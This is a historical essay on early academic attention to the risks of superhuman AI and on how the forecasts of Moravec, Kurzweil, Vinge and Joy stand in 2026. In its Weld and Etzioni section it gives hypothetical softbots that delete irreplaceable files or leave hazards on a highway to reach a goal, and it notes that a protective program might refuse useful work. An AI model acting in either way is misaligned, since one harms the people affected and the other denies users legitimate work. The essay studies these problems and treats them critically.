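### Public money for the risks of advanced AI

No government is known to have run a programme between 2000 and 2010 on how to control machines more capable than people. The nearest publicly funded work was about weapons. The US Army paid Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, to design software that would keep armed robots within the laws of war, and the Navy's research office paid for a 2008 report on the risks and ethics of military robots. Both projects dealt with robots that would carry out limited tasks under human command. Private donors supported a few people who worked on controlling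 superhuman machines, including Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute opened in 2000.

The clause in the nanotechnology Act could have been an exception. It made AI "which exceeds human capacity" a legitimate subject for a federally funded research programme when almost no other public body would mention it. There is no sign that anyone used the clause to study how to control such a machine. As the NSF had discovered in 2001, funding alone does not attract researchers, and the people most interested in the question were mostly outside the universities that applied for nanotechnology grants.

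The sums need not have been large. Applying the genome project's 3 to 5 per cent to the $22 million budget that contained DARPA's basic AI research in 1996 would have provided roughly $1 million a year, enough to employ a handful of people full time.

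## Where the forecasts did reach academic venues

The forecasts reached academic venues as well as popular books. McCarthy refereed *Mind Children* for a university press in 1986, and Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium in 1993. Over the next sixteen years the subject came up at the main American AI conference, in the field's standard textbook, in a packed hall at Stanford and on a panel of leading AI researchers. Most people involved only mentioned or debated it. The two researchers who turned part of it into a technical problem started from Isaac Asimov's stories and cited none of the five technologists.

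### Planning without doing harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's requests on a computer system. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to stop such a program from causing harm while it obeys. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. In another, a robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Minsky had warned in 1984 about programs that choose their own methods, and Weld and Etzioni's examples were cases of that problem small enough to work on.

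Weld and Etzioni posed four questions:

1. How can one define harm precisely?
2. How can a program avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should it do when its orders conflict with avoiding harm?
4. When should it prevent people from harming themselves?

They worked out partial answers for planners, programs that search for a series of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Let *W*₀ be the world when the planner receives its order, and *W*₁ to *W*ₙ the world after each of its *n* actions. They defined two kinds of constraint on a condition *C*:

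- **dont-disturb(*C*)**: if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must stay true in every later state, *W*₁ to *W*ₙ.
- **restore(*C*)**: if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true again in *W*ₙ, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's orders, and the orders take priority over constraints that require the softbot to restore what it changes. A softbot may therefore decompress old mail to search it, but it must compress the mail again afterwards if it can. It must refuse an order if the only way to carry it out is to destroy something under a dont-disturb constraint.

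Suppose every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper to free space. Before adding the deletion to its plan, it checks whether this would break the constraint. If so, there are four possible responses, but two don't apply here. The planner can go ahead if the damage already existed at the start, but this paper is still on the disk. It can prevent the circumstances in which an action does damage, but deleting a file always removes it. That leaves copying the paper to tape first, which satisfies the constraint, or dropping the deletion and looking for space elsewhere.

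Each check is fast because its running time grows only with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. This was the main advantage over a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. A planner with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case has to examine every plan to find it. Weld and Etzioni's planner could stop at the first plan that reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

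The method only worked if the planner knew everything relevant about its surroundings, nothing else could change them, and every action had a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni called relaxing these assumptions the most important open problem. They made less progress on their fourth question. They guessed that people would find a protective program extremely annoying, and noted that it might refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

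Somebody also has to write the list of constraints, and this difficulty matters more for machine supremacy. A rule about files would not stop a program from putting tar on a highway. For a machine much cleverer than its makers, the list would have to cover methods they had never imagined. Still, researchers could divide this problem into parts and test their answers.

Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms", and a few researchers responded. Around 2001 Milind Tambe and his colleagues in southern California cited it in work on software assistants that had to decide when to act alone and when to leave a decision to a person. In 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, quoted its warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe. This was a respectable influence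 for a conference paper, but it didn't amount to a field. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation had helped to pay for the original work, so public money was supporting work on this kind of question by 1994, though nobody had set up a programme for it.

### "What if you succeed?"

Many more students and researchers encountered the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Carnegie Council (2020) called "hugely influential". Near the end of the first edition, in 1995, Russell and Norvig recalled a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World* in which a character asks a panel of literary theorists "What if you were right?" and none of them seems to have thought about it. They suggested that the question "What if you succeed?" could confuse AI researchers in the same way.

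Their own answer was brief. They observed that futurists such as Edward Fredkin and Moravec thought that humanity's preservation might seem less important once it had created higher intelligences, and added, "Something to think about, anyway." About twenty years later, Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, put both passages on his slides and followed them with an actual list of research problems. Students in 1995 had got only the question. (They also met Kurzweil, but for his definition of AI.)

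In the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig wrote more about the risks of AI, including the possible end of the human race. They brought in Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's thirty-year forecast, and the books by Moravec and Kurzweil. They thought it was a leap to extrapolate exponential progress to a singularity, because earlier technologies had followed S-shaped curves. This was a fair objection, though Kurzweil's law already allowed for such curves. In 2010 they added Yudkowsky's argument that designers should build in a desire not to harm people from the start, while allowing for mistakes in their own designs.

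By then the textbook cited at least four of the five, counting Minsky, who appeared mainly for his technical research. Students could learn from it that well-known people expected machines to overtake humanity and that this might be dangerous. But unlike the chapters on search, planning and learning, the pages on machine supremacy had no methods to present.

### Spiritual robots at Stanford

Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long criticised some of AI's major projects. In 1997 he held public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity (Stanford News Service, *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*). Two years later Moravec and Kurzweil published their books on the coming century, and Hofstadter organised another meeting, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

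Engelbart (2000) passed on the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. According to the announcement, Hofstadter wanted experts to give the two books serious attention because they described shocking futures that resembled science fiction, yet were not the work of crackpots and had often been reviewed very favourably in the national press. He later called such books a mixture of good ideas and crazy ones, which were hard to separate because the writers were clever.

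The symposium took place on Saturday 1 April 2000, a few weeks after *Wired* published Joy's essay. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors, and admission was free. An attendee estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Those who couldn't get into the hall watched by video in a second room. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy gave talks, as did John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented genetic algorithms. Four others joined them on the panel:

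- John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*
- Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations

Kurzweil and Moravec restated their forecasts that machines would surpass people within the century. Kurzweil expected this to happen by copying the brain, and Moravec through successive generations of robots. Moravec's first step was now a robot vacuum cleaner that would map its owner's house. It would need 1,000 MIPS, which he thought would make it about as intelligent as a guppy.

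Holland also believed that intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. In Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an attendee quotes him as saying that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law." His example was Go. Each point on the board is empty, black or white, so enlarging the board from 19 lines a side to 20 adds 39 points and multiplies the number of arrangements by 3³⁹, or about four billion billion. A program that examined every arrangement would need 62 more doublings of computing power to finish the larger board in the same time.

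Holland was right that speed alone would not be enough for Go. But in 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players by learning which moves were worth considering, so it never had to search all the arrangements. He had also said that thirty-year predictions fail unless a strong theory supports them, and compared machine intelligence to fusion power, where decades of spending had not made up for an inadequate theory. Yet the Go program succeeded without a strong general theory of intelligence. His argument gave more reason to distrust the dates than to expect a century's delay.

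Koza based his caution on his own experiments in genetic programming, in which a computer generates many small programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and combines their parts to make the next generation. Craig Kaplan, who attended, recorded Koza's reasoning in notes that appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Koza assumed the brain has 10¹² connections, each taking about a millisecond to process information, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second. He called 10¹⁵ operations a "brain-second", and found that his programs began to match human results on particular problems after one to three brain-seconds. A computer performing a billion operations a second needs nearly twelve days to complete one brain-second.

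Koza's estimate for the brain lies between Moravec's and Kurzweil's, so he roughly agreed with them about hardware parity. But he counted the computing needed to find a program, whereas they had counted only what it takes to run one. If evolving the equivalent of a mind takes a thousand years of brain activity, a computer as powerful as a brain would need a thousand years for the search. Ten more doublings of computing power would cut that to about a year, and waiting for those doublings would add a decade or two to the forecast. The delay would be much longer only if the search were enormously larger. Kurzweil pointed out that people need to do the search only once, because they can copy the resulting program.

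The other debate was about what to do, and Joy was nearly alone in it, though Koza gave him some support. Joy warned of "knowledge of mass destruction" and called for relinquishment, but the *Slashdot* attendee could not tell what form this should take. Moravec thought there was essentially no chance of stopping technologies that were so easy and profitable to develop. He compared them to dynamite, which had spread everywhere while societies learned to deal with the occasional criminal who used it. Unlike the weapons Joy had written about, dynamite does not copy itself.

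Merkle argued that people should first find out whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. Joy asked him which biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. According to a reader who commented on *Slashdot*'s report, Joy then asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half raised their hands for attack and a third for defence. When Merkle asked who thought the question needed more study, over two thirds raised their hands.

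Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development because it might harm the world, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise. Holland took a middle position, drawing on the history of the atomic bomb. He wanted bodies to regulate the technologies and discuss their dangers, mainly to avoid unrecoverable mistakes.

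Kelly rejected the premise that robots would replace people. In the text of his talk, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species usually find new niches and seldom displace old species. He expected artificial minds to be as unlike ours as a calculator is. He also said that people should instil values in their robots before letting them go, as parents do with teenagers. This is a version of the control problem, but Kelly offered no method for solving it.

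Hofstadter admitted that he had kept serious naysayers off the panel. He invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he didn't want to spend the day on whether machines could be conscious. This was a sensible way to avoid an old argument, but it meant that almost everyone on stage accepted that machine minds were possible and differed mainly over when they would arrive. One *Slashdot* reader wanted to hear from the many researchers in neural networks, machine learning and robotics who had chosen their careers in order to build intelligent machines, instead of from people who wrote popular books. This criticism was too broad, because Holland, Koza and Moravec were working researchers. But nobody on the panel represented neural networks, the approach that later produced the most capable AI systems.

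The symposium led to a June webcast and videotapes for sale, both advertised in *spiritual robots replace us?* (2000), a notice on an academic mailing list. The Foresight Institute, whose associate Merkle had taken part, praised the symposium in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. No research project is known to have come out of it. Hofstadter told the attendee from Ceptual Institute that he had not heard the new theory of minds and machines he was hoping for.

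Hofstadter set out his reservations in an essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", which appeared in a 2005 book in Holland's honour, and spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. A blogger who attended the summit wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, which his own symposium six years earlier had been meant to provide. In an interview that Slashdot quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life" and that he preferred a world where computers were still very stupid.

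### The AAAI panel

Moravec published *Robots, After All* in *Communications of the ACM*, the computing profession's magazine, in October 2003. He explained that research robots had run on about 1 MIPS for decades and had suddenly begun to improve because they reached 1,000 MIPS during the 1990s. A leading AI journal published McDermott's criticism of Kurzweil in 2006. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs the conference where Weld and Etzioni spoke, took up the subject officially.

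AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, published by AAAI, lists 25 participants, all researchers, and none of the five technologists is among them. Etzioni and Tambe were members, as were Andrew Ng, a machine learning specialist at Stanford, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanford's driverless car.

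AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed, including by reaching or surpassing human intelligence, and what this would mean for society. On its page about the *Report from the Panel Chairs*, AAAI also asked whether the field needed guidelines for research and policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The members talked by email and telephone for several months before nineteen of them met at Asilomar in February 2009.

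The chairs chose Asilomar partly as a reminder of the biologists' 1975 meeting on gene splicing, but they acknowledged that the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress disappointing. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that some panellists thought the urgency came from non-experts, and gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and its forthcoming film adaptation as examples. A popular book had therefore helped to put the subject on the profession's agenda, even though the profession did not accept its argument.

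One of the panel's three groups dealt with the pace of AI and the control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group nevertheless recommended several kinds of work:

- research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, so that they surprise people less
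- a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and of the different forms it might take
- technical study of how likely each form is and what risks it would bring
- outreach to tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely, and why scientists feel comfortable about this

These recommendations don't fit together well. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, it was too early for a campaign to tell people it was unlikely. Horvitz and Selman also did not explain why the panel was comfortable. The closest they came was the remark about slow progress, which was decent evidence that nothing dramatic was about to happen but little evidence about what would happen after progress sped up.

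The other two groups made more specific suggestions. One wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learns about its victims, and recommended working on defences before any such attack occurred. The other considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and how people would respond to machines that express feelings they don't have. Panellists were evidently willing to prepare for harms that nobody had yet seen, as long as they could imagine building the systems that would cause them.

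Six panellists presented the findings in July at an international AI conference in Pasadena, according to IJCAI's listing, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later The New York Times headlined its story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded. The chairs published their interim report in August. A final report does not seem to have followed, since a scholarly collection on the singularity reprinted the interim one three years later, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

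Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, recalled a general feeling on the panel that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years on, he found that many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Moravec had been saying since the 1980s that perception was the hard part.

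### How far each exception got

The exceptions fall into four grades, depending on what they produced. A mention presents the idea to an academic audience, and a debate tests it against objections. A technical problem gives other researchers something to solve, and a sustained programme pays people to keep working on it. The table also includes David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity, which drew replies from other philosophers.

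| Year | Exception | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | McCarthy's review of *Mind Children* for Harvard | Mention |
| 1993 | Vinge's NASA paper | Mention, with a list of projects |
| 1994 | Weld and Etzioni's conference paper | Technical problem |
| 1995–2010 | Russell and Norvig's textbook | Mention |
| 1998 | Moravec's article on brain hardware, with commentary | Debate |
| 2000 | The Stanford symposium | Debate |
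| 2003 | Moravec in *Communications of the ACM* | Mention |
| 2006–2007 | McDermott on Kurzweil, and Goertzel's reply | Debate |
| 2008–2009 | The AAAI panel | Debate, with recommendations for research |
| 2010 | Chalmers's paper | Debate |

None of them reached the fourth grade. Vinge might deserve a higher grade for his list of projects, but most of those projects were already under way. The AAAI panel had the best chance of starting a programme. Its members ran laboratories, trained students and reviewed papers, and they had agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. But the panel could not award grants, and it had told the field that the most serious outcomes were unlikely.

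In 2013 Russell took his question, "What if We Succeed?", back to a major AI conference. He used it as the subtitle of *The Future of AI*, where he also thanked the field's leading journal for funding the panel at which he spoke.

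## The five forecasts compared, and how their dates stand in 2026

All five technologists had answered "What if we succeed?" before Russell raised the question at a conference in 2013. They agreed that machines would overtake people, but gave different reasons and dates and wanted very different things from their readers.

| | Basis of the forecast | Date | Fate of human beings | Attitude | What he asked for |
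|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Falling price of computing, and a brain estimate from the retina | Cheap hardware in the 2020s, human-level robots by 2040 | Robots displace them, after a long retirement | Content | Taxes on robot companies, and laws built into their software |
| Minsky | People can replace body and brain part by part | None for machine minds | They turn themselves into machines | Eager | Thought about what our "mind-children" should know, and who decides |
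| Vinge | Hardware trend, then a runaway | 2005 to 2030 | The human era ends, perhaps in extinction | Uneasy | Work on intelligence amplification |
| Kurzweil | Exponential trends in computing and brain scanning | 2029 for human level, 2045 for the Singularity | They merge with machines | Enthusiastic | Progress with ethical guidelines, oversight and defences |
| Joy | Molecular electronics, plus Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Possible extinction | Alarmed | Relinquishment, inspections and a code of conduct |

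All five accepted that a machine could have a mind, and all except Minsky based their dates largely on hardware. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec, and Joy relied on Moravec and Kurzweil for estimates of how much computing a mind would need.

They disagreed about whether people should welcome their successors and whether anyone could stop them. Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile, that Moravec was not worried because he thought the robots would love us. Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* that the new technologies were inevitable and that people should govern them with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Vinge also thought the Singularity was unstoppable if it was possible at all, but he wrote that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, since minds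 much like ours could end up as components inside larger machines. Only Joy thought the succession was both unwelcome and preventable.

Some of their claims have come due and others have not. In late 2026 the main ones stand as follows.

| Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky: a lifetime's memories, at three billion bits, fit on one chip | About 2004 | Confirmed |
| Moravec: broadly capable household robots | 2010 | Failed |
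| Joy: molecular electronics is mature and enormously lucrative | 2010 | Failed |
| Joy: the breakthrough to molecular assemblers | 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2023 | Failed |
| Moravec: cheap computers reach his estimate for the brain | 2020s | Roughly confirmed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Undecided |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Undecided |
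| Joy: an intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Undecided |
| Moravec: robots match people | 2040 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Undecided |

Minsky's forecast was right only about storage. Manufacturers were making memory chips of that size by the mid-2000s, but no one learned how to build a mind from them.

### Moravec's computer arrives

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold before it settled at 100 trillion operations per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his estimate in 1974 was one trillion. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new chips. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got ten trillion, which he expected a $10,000 computer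 to reach by 2020 or 2030. He later scaled up by volume instead, got 100 trillion, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

Over those decades Moravec's date slipped from about 1984 to 2030. But the budget he assumed for the computer also fell, from billions of dollars to $1,000, so the slip wasn't just one forecast failing repeatedly. More money did buy the computing power sooner. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second, the target in *Mind Children*.

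Moravec's final figure, 100 million MIPS, counts instructions, while chip makers now usually quote floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. There is no fixed ratio between the two, because some instructions do no arithmetic and others do many calculations at once. Grace (2015), checking Moravec's price curve for AI Impacts, treated 2.3 million MIPS as equal to about one trillion floating-point operations per second. At that ratio, Moravec's figure comes to about 43 trillion. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, at about 56 trillion.

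Moravec's hardware date was good. The card's rating is a peak that ordinary programs rarely reach, and the buyer also needs a computer to run the card. But if the conversion is wrong by a factor of three, the date moves by only a few years. In 2015 Grace found that computing cost about three times what Moravec's curve implied, which she considered fairly consistent with the curve.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and one cent to buy as much around 2037. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, points out that by Kurzweil's own data the 2023 figure fell short by two orders of magnitude. In 2023, $1,000 therefore bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which matches Moravec's estimate of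 the brain's power but is a hundredth of Kurzweil's. For one cent to buy 10¹⁶ by 2037, computing per dollar would have to grow ten-millionfold from its 2023 level, doubling about every seven months.

Joy's forecast of computing speed has held up better than his explanation for it. His forecast for 2030 required computing power to double every eighteen months. A new processor in 2000 performed a billion operations a second and the 2025 graphics card performs 56 trillion, a 56,000-fold increase, or one doubling every nineteen months. But Joy had expected molecular electronics to replace silicon and become hugely profitable within the decade. Manufacturers instead kept shrinking silicon circuits and ran thousands of processing units in parallel.

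A graphics card that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power does not think like a person, partly because running a mind is different from finding one, a distinction Koza drew at Stanford. By common estimates, training the leading language models of the mid-2020s took more than 10²⁵ operations. A computer doing Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Companies instead used data centres with many thousands of processors, so the most capable systems came from far larger machines than the one whose price Moravec had tracked.

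Moravec was still right that AI needed more computing power. His adviser McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI, and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Researchers have since found better methods, but the successful ones have needed enormous computing power.

### Language before housework

By 1999 Moravec was predicting that his first generation of robots would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, when engineers combined the successors of theorem-proving programs with robots that already understood their surroundings.

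Nearly the reverse happened. AI systems now solve difficult mathematical problems and write sophisticated programs, which they learned to do mainly from text. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but robots that can do the general housework Moravec described are not.

Oddly, Moravec planned to reach a general mind through robotics, even though his own paradox suggested that machines might master reasoning before physical skills. The paradox has held up fairly well, but the plan has not. One likely reason is that people had already written down an enormous amount of what they know, while no comparable record existed for physical skills such as folding laundry.

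Moravec also described what would disprove his larger theory. If computing power is what matters, he argued, then robots should acquire every human skill once they have enough of it. If they still could not learn particular skills, brains must have some ability that computers lack. It is too early to say that housework is such a skill, though it may look like one. Cheap hardware has only just reached his estimate, and progress in other areas came from years of training on plentiful data after the hardware was available.

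The order he predicted also mattered for safety, because people would have lived with three generations of simpler robots, and corrected their mistakes, before any machine could reason about its purposes. People have mostly not had that experience.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's forecast has about four years left to come true. He was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005, though few people would have expected it to.

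Whether it has arrived since depends partly on what he meant. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. AI systems of 2026 don't fit either description well. They work much faster than people and outperform most people at mathematics, but they make mistakes that few adults would make. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists three weaknesses that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had identified that April:

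- The systems do not automatically go on learning from new experience.
- They lose track of important information over long conversations and tasks.
- Their reasoning is inconsistent, so a program that solves a hard problem may fail at basic logic.

Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace in months instead of decades. Programs that write other programs are a good example of the first sign, but that sign would also appear if AI became an excellent tool and then stopped improving.

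The runaway itself depends on AI taking over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to measure how close that is. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was about 75 per cent.

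At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, counting from the scenario's publication, it would fall between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both periods are within Vinge's window. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and they expected progress to slow as companies struggled to keep adding computing power and staff. Their estimate of the pace is also based on selected metrics of AI progress, so it can't show that the final step will happen as the scenario describes.

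AI companies already use their models to write code, but that is some way from handing over the research. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), notes that in April 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting an "automated coder", a system that could do an AI company's coding in place of its people. Kokotajlo forecast it for 2028.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with a person's full range of mental abilities, span more than twenty years. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median year of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

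Some of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. As Lee points out, Benaich did not define it, so it is unclear how to grade his prediction. By the report's own count, two of its ten predictions from the year before were right, five partly right and three wrong. The expert panel's definition requires a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Hassabis's definition requires human-level cognition. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could do most office work cheaply and still fail that test.

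Hassabis has also changed his estimate quickly. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three. New evidence can justify such a change, but Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, and he runs a company that is trying to build it. It would be reasonable to treat Vinge's window as possible without treating the nearest dates as the most likely.

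### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil made two claims about 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", which, taken literally, includes housework. The claim in his bet with Mitchell Kapor is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only that a machine pass as human in a typed conversation.

Programs can already do so for a few minutes. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the programs were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent of the time.

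ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system, scored 21 per cent without the persona, so playing a part evidently helps a system pass the test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier trial with GPT-4, in which judges said they had relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. It adds that experienced judges, and those familiar with language models, were better at spotting the machine.

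The bet is considerably harder. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out these rules:

- Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.
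- A committee picks the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third.

The result depends heavily on the judges. If each judge independently has a probability *p* of taking the computer for a person, the chance that at least two of the three do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.73 this is about 82 per cent, though the 73 per cent came from a forced choice between two candidates and can't be applied directly here. If two hours of expert questioning reduced *p* to 0.3, the chance would be about 22 per cent, and the computer would still have to do well enough in the ranking.

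Forecasters on Metaculus favoured Kurzweil to win. Their median date for a machine to pass a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges was May 2029, close to his deadline. If he wins, he will have been right about conversation, but his claim that a machine can do everything a person can do will need separate evidence.

His forecast for 2045 is less plausible, even though it has nineteen years to run. It depended on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. Letters from Prometheus gives 10¹⁹ as the most that anyone might get by then, and a much lower figure as more likely. Kurzweil has kept the date but seems to have reduced the claim. He used to speak of multiplying human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* quotes him telling *The Guardian* that it would be a millionfold. A thousandfold reduction is about ten doublings,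 which he would once have counted as several years of progress.

### What a correct date would prove

If a machine did match people at everything in 2029, Kurzweil's date would be right, but his main argument for it would still have failed in two places. $1,000 did not buy the computing power he estimated for a brain by 2023, and engineers did not get the software by scanning brains. These two errors would have shifted the date in opposite directions. Similarly, computers kept close to Joy's schedule without the molecular electronics he expected to drive them. When a forecaster gets the date right but the reasons wrong, the argument is no guide to what happens next.

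A correct forecast is also weaker evidence for the argument behind it when its window is wide. A reader in 1993 who was sure that superhuman intelligence would come within a century, but had no idea when, would have given the 25 years from 2005 to 2030 a 25 per cent chance. Even if Vinge's argument made its arrival in that window certain, a correct forecast would raise the odds of his argument over the reader's guess by only a factor of four. It would not support his claim that the human era would end shortly afterwards, because that claim depends on the runaway.

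The people he and Joy were addressing could not have known any of this. In 1993 a reader could see that hardware had improved steadily and that earlier forecasts, such as Good's guess of 1978, had failed. Vinge's best warning sign, a levelling off in hardware, was not due for about ten years. In 2000 a reader could compare Kurzweil's curves with Holland's doubts about software, but could not know who would be closer in 2026.

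Such a reader could still have examined the steps of each argument, or asked how likely a date had to be before it was worth preparing for. Someone who gave Vinge's window a one in ten chance would not have been wrong if nothing had happened by 2030, and would have had the same reason to prepare either way. Waiting to see whether Vinge was right would have meant waiting until 2030, when it would be too late to prepare if he was.

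## Why no research programme followed: the rival explanations

Preparing for machine supremacy would have taken a research programme, and by 2010 nobody had built one. At least seven explanations are plausible, and several could be true together. But each predicts something different, so the cases can show which mattered most.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| No workable problem: the forecasts gave dates and scenarios but nothing to solve | Research starts when someone states a problem that others can attack |
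| The authors' wishes: most welcomed the machines or thought them unstoppable | An author who feared the machines asks for work on control |
| Embarrassment: failed forecasts taught AI researchers to avoid the subject | The silence starts after the failures |
| Incentives: funders and journals rewarded narrow, measurable results, while popular books gave freedom and readers | Researchers take up the question when someone pays them to |
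| Standing: the authors had no authority on this question | More eminent people get a better response |
| Rejection: experts examined the claims and found them wrong | Experts examine the claims early enough to explain the neglect |
| Waiting: the relevant machines did not exist | Research starts when the machines arrive |

### Dates but no problem to solve

A computer scientist who read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and wanted to help would not have known where to start, because Kurzweil gave dates and predictions but nothing to measure, prove or repair. By contrast, the toxicologists who later studied carbon nanotubes could buy samples and test them.

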